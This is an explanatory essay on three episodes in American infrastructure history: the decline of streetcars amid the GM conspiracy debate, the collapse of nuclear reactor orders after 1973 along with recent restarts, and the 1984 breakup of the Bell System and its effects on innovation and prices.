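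In *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, Cudahy (1998) replied to Slater that economics alone can't explain the change and that public policy, often illogical, also mattered. He had criticised Snell in an earlier book and wasn't defending him here, and he remembered the new buses as more comfortable and easier to board. In *The Streetcar Conspiracy*, a letter to American Heritage about Post's article, a transport planner defended the conspiracy theory. The planner wrote that streetcars in Washington, D.C., ran on 18 per cent of the route mileage, carried 50.5 per cent of the passengers and made a profit, while the buses lost money. Each mile of streetcar route therefore carried more than four times as many passengers as a mile of bus route. These figures support keeping streetcars on the busiest streets, but they don't show that streetcars would have done better than buses on other streets.

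### Would the streetcars have gone anyway?

Much of the streetcar's decline came before GM's purchases, so they cannot have caused all of it. Ridership fell by almost half between 1920 and the mid-1930s, partly because of the Depression. Slater's count of 39 streetcar-only cities, 4 per cent of the total, implies that about 975 cities had public transport in 1937. Roughly 490 of these had only buses. National City Lines owned about 20 city systems at the end of that year. Even if it had converted all of them, it would account for only about 4 per cent of the cities that had switched to buses.

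This shows that the group did not start the decline, but it is weaker evidence about what happened later. The cities that converted early were mostly small, whereas big cities still had busy lines in the 1940s, when National City Lines bought into several of them. Big cities where the group was never in charge are a better guide to this period. Denver closed its last streetcar line in 1950. Minneapolis and St. Paul replaced theirs with GM buses by 1954, under local managers who were later convicted of fraud. Detroit's city government closed its own lines by 1956. In Washington, Congress required a new operator to convert to buses as a condition of its franchise, and the last streetcar ran in January 1962. Streetcars lasted until 1963 in Baltimore and Los Angeles and until 1966 in St. Louis, although National City Lines had entered all three cities. Closing dates are a crude measure, because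 Los Angeles had lost most of its lines long before the last one closed, but they give no sign that streetcars generally survived where the group stayed away.

Britain also scrapped its trams, though GM had no part in running its buses. Operators had abandoned 18 tram systems by 1930, then closed another 28 in 1931–35 and 11 in 1936–39. London's last tram of that era ran in 1952 and Glasgow's in 1962. This is strong evidence that streetcars could disappear without GM. It is weaker evidence that they had to disappear, because British law made tramway operators maintain part of the road, a burden American companies also carried.

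Many cities in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and eastern Europe kept large streetcar networks, as did Toronto and Melbourne, so Slater overstates his case when he writes that virtually all other countries replaced theirs too. Sovacool and colleagues treat the American streetcar as a case of substitution, but they take their figures from Slater and so add no independent support for his view. The cities that kept their streetcars also had buses and, sooner or later, mass car ownership. This suggests that competition from buses and cars made decline likely, and that public ownership, subsidy and road policy affected how much survived. Grübler's railway figures suggested the same.

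### What National City Lines may have changed

National City Lines may still have sped up the change. The transport analyst David Jones, whose account Bianco prefers to Snell's, thinks GM aimed to create a market for diesel buses. Operators distrusted the diesel engine when GM introduced it, and only seven would use it in the first year. By 1940, 75 companies were running 680 diesel buses, mostly GM's. Jones thinks the main harms were GM's dominance of the bus market and the loss of routes that trolleybuses could have served more cheaply. His account fits the supply contracts better than Snell's does, since the contracts guaranteed sales of buses, tyres and fuel whether or not anyone bought a car.

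Faster conversion mattered because it was hard to undo. Quinby warned city officials in 1946 that if they gave up the old tracks, nobody would finance a new electric railway. Tracks in ordinary streets were a minor loss because they shared the road with other traffic. The greater loss was the separate strips of land that kept some suburban lines clear of cars. Los Angeles could reuse much of the Pacific Electric's old route when it opened a light rail line to Long Beach in 1990. Elsewhere, owners sold or built over such routes, and later planners had to buy land or dig tunnels. No study cited here measures how many more of these routes would have survived without National City Lines.

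### Modern streetcars

Streetcars began to return in 2001, when Portland, Oregon, opened a line with modern vehicles. About a dozen cities followed, including Tucson, Atlanta, Cincinnati, Detroit and Milwaukee. Most of their lines are only two to four miles long and share at least some lanes with cars, so traffic delays the new streetcars as it did the old ones. Post attributed the revival of street rail to idealised images of the past. The planner who wrote to *American Heritage* replied that cities chose light rail on its merits, and that some car owners will ride a train but not a bus.

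New streetcar lines have had mixed results so far. Kansas City, which had closed its last old streetcar line in 1957, opened a free two-mile line in 2016. Local voters approved special taxes to pay for it, and an extension of about 3.5 miles opened in October 2025. Washington also opened a free line in 2016, but it built just over two miles of a planned network of about 37. Parked cars sometimes blocked the track, and the line's funding depended on the city's budget every year. Few residents or businesses had come to rely on such a short line, so the money already spent on it did little to protect it. Mayor Muriel Bowser proposed replacing it with buses in 2025, and the city ended the service on 31 March 2026.

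## Why did the United States stop ordering nuclear power plants?

Unlike American streetcars, which lost their passengers to cars and buses, American nuclear power plants kept their customers. Most of those that opened ran for decades, but utilities stopped ordering new ones. They ordered a record 42 reactors in 1973, only 4 in 1975, and none for about thirty years after 1978. Orders had therefore collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the collapse. On 28 March 1979, the core of the plant's second reactor partly melted. The accident released little radiation, but it remains the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power, and it may have helped to prevent a recovery in orders.

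### Orders and cancellations

According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors from 1953 onwards and cancelled 124 of them. By the end of 1970 they had ordered 117 and cancelled none.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Operable reactors at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
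| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

Another 23 cancellations followed between 1983 and 1995, bringing the total to 124. Of these, 53 (43 per cent) came before the end of 1978. Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, who study energy costs, put the share at 40 per cent in a 2013 article and again in Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*.

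The orders are stronger evidence than the cancellations, because a utility could take years to give up on a plant it no longer needed. Utilities placed 41 orders between 1974 and 1978 and later cancelled them all. Some observers noticed the trouble at the time. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's history of the industry, published in 1978, the year before the accident, was subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

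### How the causes compounded

A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to fuel, so it pays only if it runs at close to full power for many years. Utilities therefore had to predict demand a decade ahead. This was easy from about 1960 until the early 1970s, because electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to about 3 per cent.

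A utility with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts that expected 7 per cent annual growth would have planned to supply 1,967 megawatts ten years later. If demand had grown at 3 per cent instead, it would have reached only 1,344 megawatts, and almost two-thirds of the expected growth would not have occurred. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, show the national effect of such shortfalls. Utilities aim for spare capacity of 15 to 20 per cent above peak demand, but they had 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and the figure stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984.

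Interest rates rose at the same time, peaking at about 20 per cent around 1980. This added more to the cost of a reactor than to that of a coal plant, because a reactor needed more capital and took longer to finish.

The reactors were also harder to build than their buyers had expected. Manufacturers scaled up their designs before the first large plants had run for long, and some builders started construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete. New safety rules issued during construction could then force builders to tear out finished work. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the cables that controlled the reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, responded with new fire rules, and it issued many more rules after Three Mile Island.

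State commissions set the prices private utilities charged, which normally covered the cost of any plant the commission judged prudent, plus a return for shareholders. As long as commissions approved nearly everything, utilities had little reason to avoid an expensive plant. But in the 1980s several commissions had to rule on reactors that had cost many times their estimates and whose power nobody needed yet. In 1985 New York's commission refused to let the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island recover about $1.4 billion. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988, after state law had barred it from charging customers for its Seabrook plant until the plant ran. These decisions came too late to explain the collapse in orders, but they gave utilities good reason not to order again.

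Each of these problems made the others worse. A utility with too much capacity had little reason to hurry, so it slowed construction. The longer a plant took, the more new rules it had to meet, and each redesign to meet them delayed it further. Interest accumulated throughout. The utility eventually had to ask for higher prices, which gave customers a reason to use less electricity.

### What a delay costs

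A utility pays interest on an unfinished plant but can't sell any power from it. If it spends evenly over T years and borrows at an interest rate of r, compounded continuously, the cost on completion is the cost before interest multiplied by

(exp(rT) − 1)/(rT)

At 12 per cent interest, a plant that costs $1 billion before interest comes to $1.46 billion if construction takes 6 years and $2.24 billion if it takes 12. The percentage increase depends only on the interest rate multiplied by the construction time, so doubling either one has the same effect. At 6 per cent over 6 years, the plant would cost $1.20 billion. Doubling either the rate or the time adds $0.26 billion, while doubling both adds $1.03 billion, about four times as much.

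A delay also costs more if it comes after the money has been spent, because interest accrues on the full amount while the plant stands idle. If the utility spends the whole $1 billion in the first 6 years and then waits another 6 for modifications or a licence, the bill reaches about $3 billion.

Part of this increase is inflation. If prices rise by 7 per cent a year, the real interest rate is about 5 per cent, and doubling the construction time raises the cost in constant dollars from $1.17 billion to $1.37 billion. This increase is much smaller, but the utility still had to borrow the larger, unadjusted sum, and its customers faced a sudden rise in electricity prices when the plant opened.

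### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of local public utilities in Washington state, ran out of money in this way. In the early 1970s it set out to build three reactors, then added two more, because planners expected the region to need more electricity than its hydroelectric dams could supply. In 1976 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, warned local utilities that it could not promise to meet the growth in their needs after 1983. Eighty-eight utilities then signed contracts for shares in plants 4 and 5. The contracts required them to pay whether or not the plants ever produced electricity, and the Supply System borrowed $2.25 billion against that commitment.

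By 1981 managers expected the five plants to cost about $24 billion, up from an early estimate of about $4 billion. Design changes and poorly coordinated contractors had caused long delays, demand was growing more slowly than the planners had forecast, and investors wanted double-digit interest even on tax-free bonds. In November, Washington's voters approved an initiative that required a public vote before further borrowing for large power plants. The Supply System had already stopped work on plants 4 and 5, and it cancelled them in January 1982. It soon suspended plants 1 and 3 and never finished them.

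In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had legal authority to sign the contracts for plants 4 and 5. That summer the Supply System defaulted on the $2.25 billion in bonds for those plants, the largest municipal bond default in U.S. history at that point. Plant 2 opened in 1984 and still runs as the Columbia Generating Station.

The Supply System stopped construction because it could no longer borrow enough to continue. The NRC did not order it to stop, and because it was a public body, no state commission could refuse to let it recover its costs. Safety rules and the voters' initiative had made borrowing harder, but the plants would have needed an enormous amount of new money even without the initiative.

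### Why did reactors become so expensive?

Researchers agree that American reactors became more expensive, but they disagree about how much of the increase was due to Three Mile Island. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005* (2007), Koomey and Hultman estimated the full cost of electricity from 99 American reactors. They warned that several forecasts for new plants assumed costs well below the historical median.

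Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the accident sharply raised the cost of plants then under construction and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result. The underlying study is Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, which compares the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight costs exclude interest paid during construction. These costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. The study concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

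The policy writer Roger Pielke also blames changing regulation, and takes his main evidence from their data. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. He argues that the extra cost must reflect redesign and repeated work, since overnight costs exclude interest. But the reactors under construction had also been started later and faced slower growth in demand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the accident's effect. One of them, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study.

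Koomey and colleagues objected that leaving out interest hides much of what made reactors a bad investment. They added that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs had clearly fallen in recent decades, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility and had not been audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the 2016 study gave the number of South Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. They also noted, citing the same study, that interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. In the worked example above, the shares are 32 per cent for a 6-year build and 55 per cent for a 12-year build.

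In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. The distinction is fair, because a plant can exceed its budget even if it costs less than the one before. Gilbert and colleagues had relied partly on data showing that more than 97 per cent of 180 reactors went over budget. Overnight costs are the better measure of whether reactors became physically harder to build. But utilities had to pay the interest too, so total cost is more useful for explaining why they stopped ordering. Rising costs among plants already under construction in 1979 can't explain why orders had collapsed by 1975.

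Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, used plants' cost accounts to look for the sources of the rise in construction costs. They first tested whether builders had learned to repeat a design cheaply, and found that they had not. Costs rose for all four main standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

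They attributed 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for one Westinghouse design to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. By the end of the period, workers installed 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. Interviews with building workers suggest that this was partly because they were idle for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often waiting for tools, materials or another crew. By contrast, reactors needed only 25 to 50 per cent more material than in the early 1970s, according to a 1980 Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate reported by the think tank IFP.

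Both regulation and poor management raise indirect costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, and attribute about 30 per cent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. This figure excludes the cost of design changes made to meet safety rules, so it probably understates the effect of regulation. It also covers a structure that made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and it depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change.

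### Economics or politics?

In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John L. Campbell gave more weight to politics and institutions. Dozens of American utilities bought reactors from four competing manufacturers, and no one could impose a standard design on them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, which gave critics reason to distrust the agency, and in 1974 Congress voted to split it up. Opponents could challenge plants in licensing hearings and in the courts. Campbell argued that these arrangements turned ordinary technical and financial problems into a crisis the industry couldn't solve.

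France is his most useful comparison. It suffered the same oil shock, but its government responded in 1974 by expanding nuclear construction. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered standard reactors in large batches. Grubler has shown that costs rose there too, though by less than in the United States. By the 1980s, France had more nuclear capacity than it needed. The state could continue the expensive programme because it owned the utility and guaranteed its debts.

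Campbell's account and the economic one explain partly different things. Slower demand and higher interest rates explain why American utilities lost interest in reactors in the mid-1970s. The utilities also cancelled many coal plants, which opposition to nuclear power can't explain. Political institutions explain why the bad news had such an immediate effect, since private lenders and elected or appointed commissioners could each refuse to pay. Opponents of nuclear power probably did most of their damage by causing delays, which cost far more at 12 per cent interest than at 6.

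Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together affected new orders more than the accident did. The order figures strongly support this for the years before 1979. The evidence is weaker for later years, because no one can observe what utilities would have ordered after demand caught up with capacity if the accident had not happened.

### The plants that kept running

Nuclear power kept growing after orders stopped because utilities were still finishing reactors they had ordered before 1974. The number in operation rose from 70 in 1978 to a peak of 112 in 1990. After that, output continued to rise without any net increase in capacity, as these EIA figures show. The 2010 figures come from a later EIA table.

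| Year | Capacity (million kilowatts) | Output (billion kilowatt-hours) | Capacity factor | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 22.7 | 83.5 | 53.5% | 4.5% |
| 1978 | 50.8 | 276.4 | 64.5% | 12.5% |
| 1990 | 99.6 | 576.9 | 66.0% | 19.0% |
| 2003 | 98.8 | 763.7 | 88.2% | 19.8% |
| 2010 | 101.0 | 807.0 | 91.2% | 19.6% |

The capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. It rose because plants broke down less often and operators refuelled them more quickly. Output grew by 40 per cent between 1990 and 2010 from almost the same capacity. The NRC also extended most reactors' licences from 40 to 60 years.

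New construction stalled, but nuclear power's market share grew for more than a decade after the last order because the plants already ordered took so long to build. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, supplied more than 800,000 homes.

The fleet began to shrink in the 2010s, when cheap natural gas lowered the price of electricity and demand hardly grew. Three Mile Island's first reactor closed in September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Duane Arnold in Iowa closed in 2020 and Palisades in Michigan in 2022. American owners closed these reactors mostly because they were losing money on them, whereas Germany closed working reactors by law.

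### The revival

In 2005, Congress tried to restart construction with tax credits and loan guarantees. By the end of 2011, companies had applied to build 28 reactors, according to *Nuclear Energy*, a set of official notes on the statistics. They began only four, two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned their two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

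Vogtle's owners kept building and opened their two reactors in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. The project cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. It survived partly because the federal government guaranteed $12 billion of its loans and a state law let Georgia Power, the main owner, charge customers for financing costs during construction. The Supply System had lacked both protections.

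More recent efforts have focused on existing reactors. By October 2026 the Department of Energy was lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen Palisades, Duane Arnold and Three Mile Island's first reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Together they can produce 2.25 gigawatts, about 2 per cent of the country's nuclear capacity. Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand* adds that no commercial reactor is known to have returned to service after its owner began decommissioning it.

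Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, originally planned to generate power in autumn 2025, but inspectors found about 1,400 cracked tubes in the steam generators. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that a fuel assembly tipped over by 30 degrees during loading in September 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), the plant had its fuel loaded by 30 November but had not restarted. Holtec has a contract to sell power by 1 March 2027 and a federal loan guarantee worth up to $1.52 billion. WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) quotes a local opponent who calls the plant a "zombie reactor". Its licence expires in 2031, so Holtec will need an extension to run it for long.

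Crane should follow in 2027 and Duane Arnold in 2029. The NRC finished its environmental review of Crane in September 2026, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports, but still had to authorise fuel loading. Both plants have customers that want electricity for AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract with Crane and Google is working with Duane Arnold's owner. In 2025, Amazon agreed to buy power from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and Meta from Clinton in Illinois, both of which were already running.

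These contracts remove the risk that nobody will need the electricity, which was one of the risks that stopped orders in the 1970s. They do less about the cost of construction. Crane's owner expects to spend $1.6 billion to reopen an 835-megawatt reactor, or about $1,900 a kilowatt, while Vogtle cost more than $15,000 a kilowatt. A company that wants nuclear power soon therefore has reason to prefer an old reactor, but few closed plants are in good enough condition to reopen.

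In May 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up new construction. The orders required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. They also set goals of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Faster licensing shortens the wait before construction, when a company has spent relatively little, but it does not prevent idle crews or unfinished designs once building starts.

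At the end of 2025, nobody was building a large commercial reactor in the United States. Kairos Power was building a small test reactor in Tennessee that will not generate electricity, and TerraPower had begun preparatory work for a 345-megawatt demonstration plant in Wyoming. The state-owned utility Santee Cooper had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to study whether to finish the two reactors abandoned at V.C. Summer in 2017.

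## How was the Bell System broken up, and how much of the breakup lasted?

The Bell System's parent, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 under an antitrust settlement with the US government. The system was not losing customers, as the streetcars had, or short of orders, as the reactor builders were. Within 25 years most of the companies created by the split had merged again, and one of them had bought AT&T and taken its name, but they had not rebuilt the old monopoly.

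### The system before 1984

In 1974 the Bell System employed a million people, about 1.1 per cent of the American workforce, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Its revenue was 1.7 per cent of GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020. Its 22 operating companies provided more than 85 per cent of local telephone service, and AT&T's Long Lines department had about 85 per cent of the long-distance market. Western Electric, which made the system's telephones and exchanges, had 82 per cent of the equipment market. Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, did the research.

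State commissions regulated local rates, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate ones. American Heritage's *The Dangers of the Regulated Life* (2025) describes how AT&T, under their supervision, used high long-distance rates to keep local service cheap. Suppose a household's line costs $25 a month to provide and the local company charges $15 for it. Long-distance calls have to cover the other $10. If the household makes 50 minutes of them a month, the subsidy adds 20 cents a minute to their price. A rival that uses the same line without contributing to its cost can undercut AT&T by up to 20 cents a minute, even if it is no more efficient.

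AT&T also averaged its rates across the country, although a call on a busy route between two large cities costs much less to carry than a call between two small towns. A rival could therefore build only on the busy routes. AT&T called this "creamskimming" and cited the threat of it to justify keeping competitors out.

### How the monopoly was opened

The Justice Department first tried to separate Western Electric from AT&T in 1949. Harold Greene, the judge in the later case, recounts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983) how AT&T avoided the separation. In 1953 the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The Secretary of Defense then told Brownell, in a letter that AT&T had written, that losing Western Electric would damage vital defence projects.

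The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that left the Bell System intact. The decree limited AT&T to regulated communications, which kept it out of the computer industry. AT&T also had to license its existing patents for free and its later ones for a reasonable royalty.

Greene thought this decree "patently inadequate", but the licences did have an effect. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how many later inventions built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents held by other companies. The decree led to a lasting increase in inventions based on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) put the overall increase at 17 per cent and credited it mainly to young and small companies. Telecommunications was probably different because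 a firm that used a Bell invention in a telephone exchange had one main potential customer, the Bell System, which bought from Western Electric, while a firm that used it in a computer had many possible buyers.

Two rulings ended AT&T's control over what customers could attach to its network. AT&T forbade attachments it had not supplied, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped on to a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. The FCC sided with AT&T, but in 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the agency, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them and harmed nobody else. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban altogether in the case of the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network.

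AT&T then required outside equipment to connect through a protective device that AT&T supplied. The government later showed at trial that AT&T demanded the device even for equipment that was very unlikely to cause harm, but not for identical equipment that AT&T sold itself. The FCC eventually replaced the devices with a certification system, and AT&T couldn't prove that the change had damaged the network.

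Microwave radio made it easier to enter the long-distance business because it sends calls from tower to tower and needs no continuous wire. In 1959 the FCC let large organisations build microwave links for their own use. In 1963 a small firm, Microwave Communications Inc. (MCI), applied to build a link between Chicago and St. Louis and sell capacity on it to other businesses. The FCC approved the application in 1969, believing it was allowing competition only in private lines. But in the mid-1970s MCI began selling Execunet, which let customers dial into its network from an ordinary telephone and call any number in the distant cities it served. The FCC ordered MCI to stop, but an appeal court reversed the order in 1977 because the FCC had never decided that AT&T should have a monopoly on such calls. In 1978 the court ruled that AT&T had to connect them.

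*The fall of the Bell system* (Temin and Galambos, 1987) traces the erosion of AT&T's position to these small openings. Each opening created companies that had a reason to ask for more, though the regulators were not trying to end the monopoly.

### Why AT&T agreed to the breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, charging that it used its control of local telephone service to shut out rivals in long-distance service and equipment. The trial did not open until January 1981. That September, after hearing the government's evidence, Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration to drop the case or settle on weak terms.

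AT&T commissioned Temin and Galambos's history and gave them complete access. Spinuzzi (2005) reviewed the book and found it sympathetic to the company but painstakingly researched, so it is a better guide to how AT&T's managers saw their choices than to whether the government was right. According to the book, Charles Brown, who became chairman in 1979, was more willing than his predecessor to give up the integrated system, and he wanted to end years of uncertainty. Greene seemed likely to rule against the company. Congress was considering bills that would restrict AT&T without ending the lawsuit. A jury had awarded MCI $1.8 billion in 1980, and although a later trial greatly reduced the sum, a government victory would have encouraged other rivals to sue. The 1956 decree also kept AT&T out of computing while telephone exchanges were becoming computers.

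Brown therefore accepted Baxter's terms. AT&T would give up the local companies, which made up most of its assets but had their prices set by state commissions. It would keep long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the court would lift the 1956 restrictions. Many observers overestimated what AT&T could do with its new freedom and thought it had done well. History of Computer Communications quotes one consultant who suggested people might ask "if AT&T lost any power at all". But AT&T struggled in computers. It bought the computer maker NCR for about $7.5 billion in 1991 and spun it off five years later.

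The two sides announced the settlement on 8 January 1982, the day the Justice Department also dropped its case against IBM.

### The design of the settlement

Baxter's theory was that one company shouldn't own both a regulated monopoly and a competitive business that depends on it. A long-distance carrier needs a local company's wires at both ends of a call. If the local company also sells long-distance service, it can give its rivals poor connections. It can also record some long-distance costs as local ones, so that local customers, who have no other provider, pay for them. Limits on its profit from local service give it more reason to do so. Once the two businesses are separated, the local company has no long-distance service to favor or subsidize.

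To decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, Greene compared it with two alternatives. Separating Western Electric and Bell Laboratories from AT&T would have left the company just as able to obstruct long-distance rivals. A detailed list of forbidden practices would have needed constant policing. There was evidence that for thirty years AT&T had moved from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators and courts blocked each one. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to regulate it effectively. Greene concluded that to enforce such a list, the court would have to duplicate that bureau, with no reason to expect better results.

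The 22 operating companies became seven regional ones. AT&T's shareholders received one share in each of the seven for every ten AT&T shares they held, so the breakup did not immediately change who owned the equipment.

Separation alone could not make the market fair, because Bell's engineers had designed the local exchanges to work with Long Lines. Callers dialed ten or eleven digits to reach another city through AT&T, but 22 or 23 through a competitor. The settlement required the regional companies to give every carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. They had to start providing this access in 1984, extend it to a third of a carrier's subscribers by 1985, and offer it for all of them on request by September 1986. Customers could then choose a carrier such as MCI in advance and dial the usual number of digits.

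The regional companies still had local monopolies, so the settlement restricted what else they could sell. They could not carry calls between the local areas that the decree defined, provide information services or manufacture telephone equipment. The parties had also proposed to bar them from selling telephones and publishing the Yellow Pages, but Greene refused. He saw little danger to competition from either, and profits from the Yellow Pages helped hold down local bills. California estimated that losing those profits would add $2 a month to local bills.

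### What happened to innovation and productivity

Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the breakup increased innovation by comparing 232 narrow fields of technology, in which the Bell System had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, with more than 6,000 neighbouring fields in which Bell had been less active. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies that already had patents contributed 63 per cent of the increase, and companies with none contributed the rest. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies within Bell's fields.

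A company can file more patents without inventing more, but research spending rose too. Telecommunications firms outside the Bell System spent about 4 per cent of their sales on research before the breakup and about 6 per cent after it. Legal changes around 1980 had encouraged software patents and opened up data services, but the increase in patents is still 16 per cent when those areas are excluded. The effect of the breakup is harder to separate from that of the FCC's earlier decisions. MCI and the equipment makers were already expanding, and some of their research might have happened without the breakup, a few years later. The sharp change after 1982 suggests that the breakup contributed to the increase, but not that it caused all of it.

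The equipment business also quickly became more competitive. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. In *The dynamics of productivity in the telecommunications equipment industry*, Olley and Pakes (1992) used records from individual factories to study how this competition affected productivity. They had to solve two statistical problems. Managers of productive factories tend to hire more workers and buy more materials, so output that comes from better management can look like the result of those extra inputs. Unproductive factories also close and drop out of the data. To correct for both problems, they inferred each factory's productivity partly from how much its owner invested, and allowed for the chance that it would close.

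They found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, although the average factory did not improve faster. The gain came from unproductive factories shrinking or closing while better ones expanded. If one factory makes 10 units per worker and another makes 20, an industry with half its workers in each averages 15. Moving workers until the better factory has 80 per cent of them raises the average to 18, even though neither factory has become more productive. The 1996 published version keeps this explanation. But the study covers deregulation as a whole, including the opening that began with the Carterfone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the breakup.

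### Who gained from the change in prices

Long-distance prices fell and local prices rose. Congressional Research Service (1987) reproduces a news report in which the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, said that long-distance rates had fallen by 30 per cent since the breakup, while local rates had risen by about $5 a month. He said anyone who made $4.65 of long-distance calls a month was saving money, but that estimate included only a $2 monthly charge that the FCC had added to telephone bills. A household whose local bill had risen by the full $5 had to make about $11.67 of long-distance calls a month at the new prices to break even. This helps explain why the Consumer Federation of America found that residential customers had lost more on local service than they gained on long-distance calls.

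Competition caused only part of the fall in long-distance prices. From 1984 the FCC moved some of the cost of local lines from per-minute long-distance prices to the fixed monthly charge, which reduced the old subsidy. It could have done this even if AT&T had not been broken up. According to FCC (1987), the price of interstate calls fell by 13.1 per cent in the year to August 1987, while the price of local service rose by 3.5 per cent. The price of telephone service as a whole fell by 1.4 per cent, while consumer prices rose by 4.3 per cent.

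But telephone service had been getting relatively cheaper for decades. Between 1935 and 1988, its price rose an average of 2.0 percentage points a year more slowly than consumer prices overall. The gap was 1.8 points between 1978 and 1988, so there is no sign that the breakup had sped up the decline in relative price by then. Higher local prices did not drive many people off the network either, though some states had feared they would. GAO's *Telephone Communications*, a 1986 report by Congress's auditors, found that the share of households with a telephone had stayed fairly stable since 1983.

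Competition took longer to weaken AT&T's hold on long-distance service. In 1990 the company still had more than 70 per cent of the market, and Shepherd predicted that its share would fall more slowly or start to rise once regulators let it price freely (Shepherd and Graniere 1990). By the late 1990s it had less than half the market. The economist Robert Crandall judged in *After the Breakup* that the gains in efficiency had outweighed any losses from dividing the system.

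### Was Bell Labs' research a loss?

The strongest argument against the breakup is that it changed how Bell Laboratories was funded. Before 1984 the local companies paid for much of the laboratory's work through licence contracts, so telephone customers were supporting research that might take decades to pay off or might mostly benefit other industries. The laboratory produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. After the breakup AT&T had to fund research from businesses in which it faced competition.

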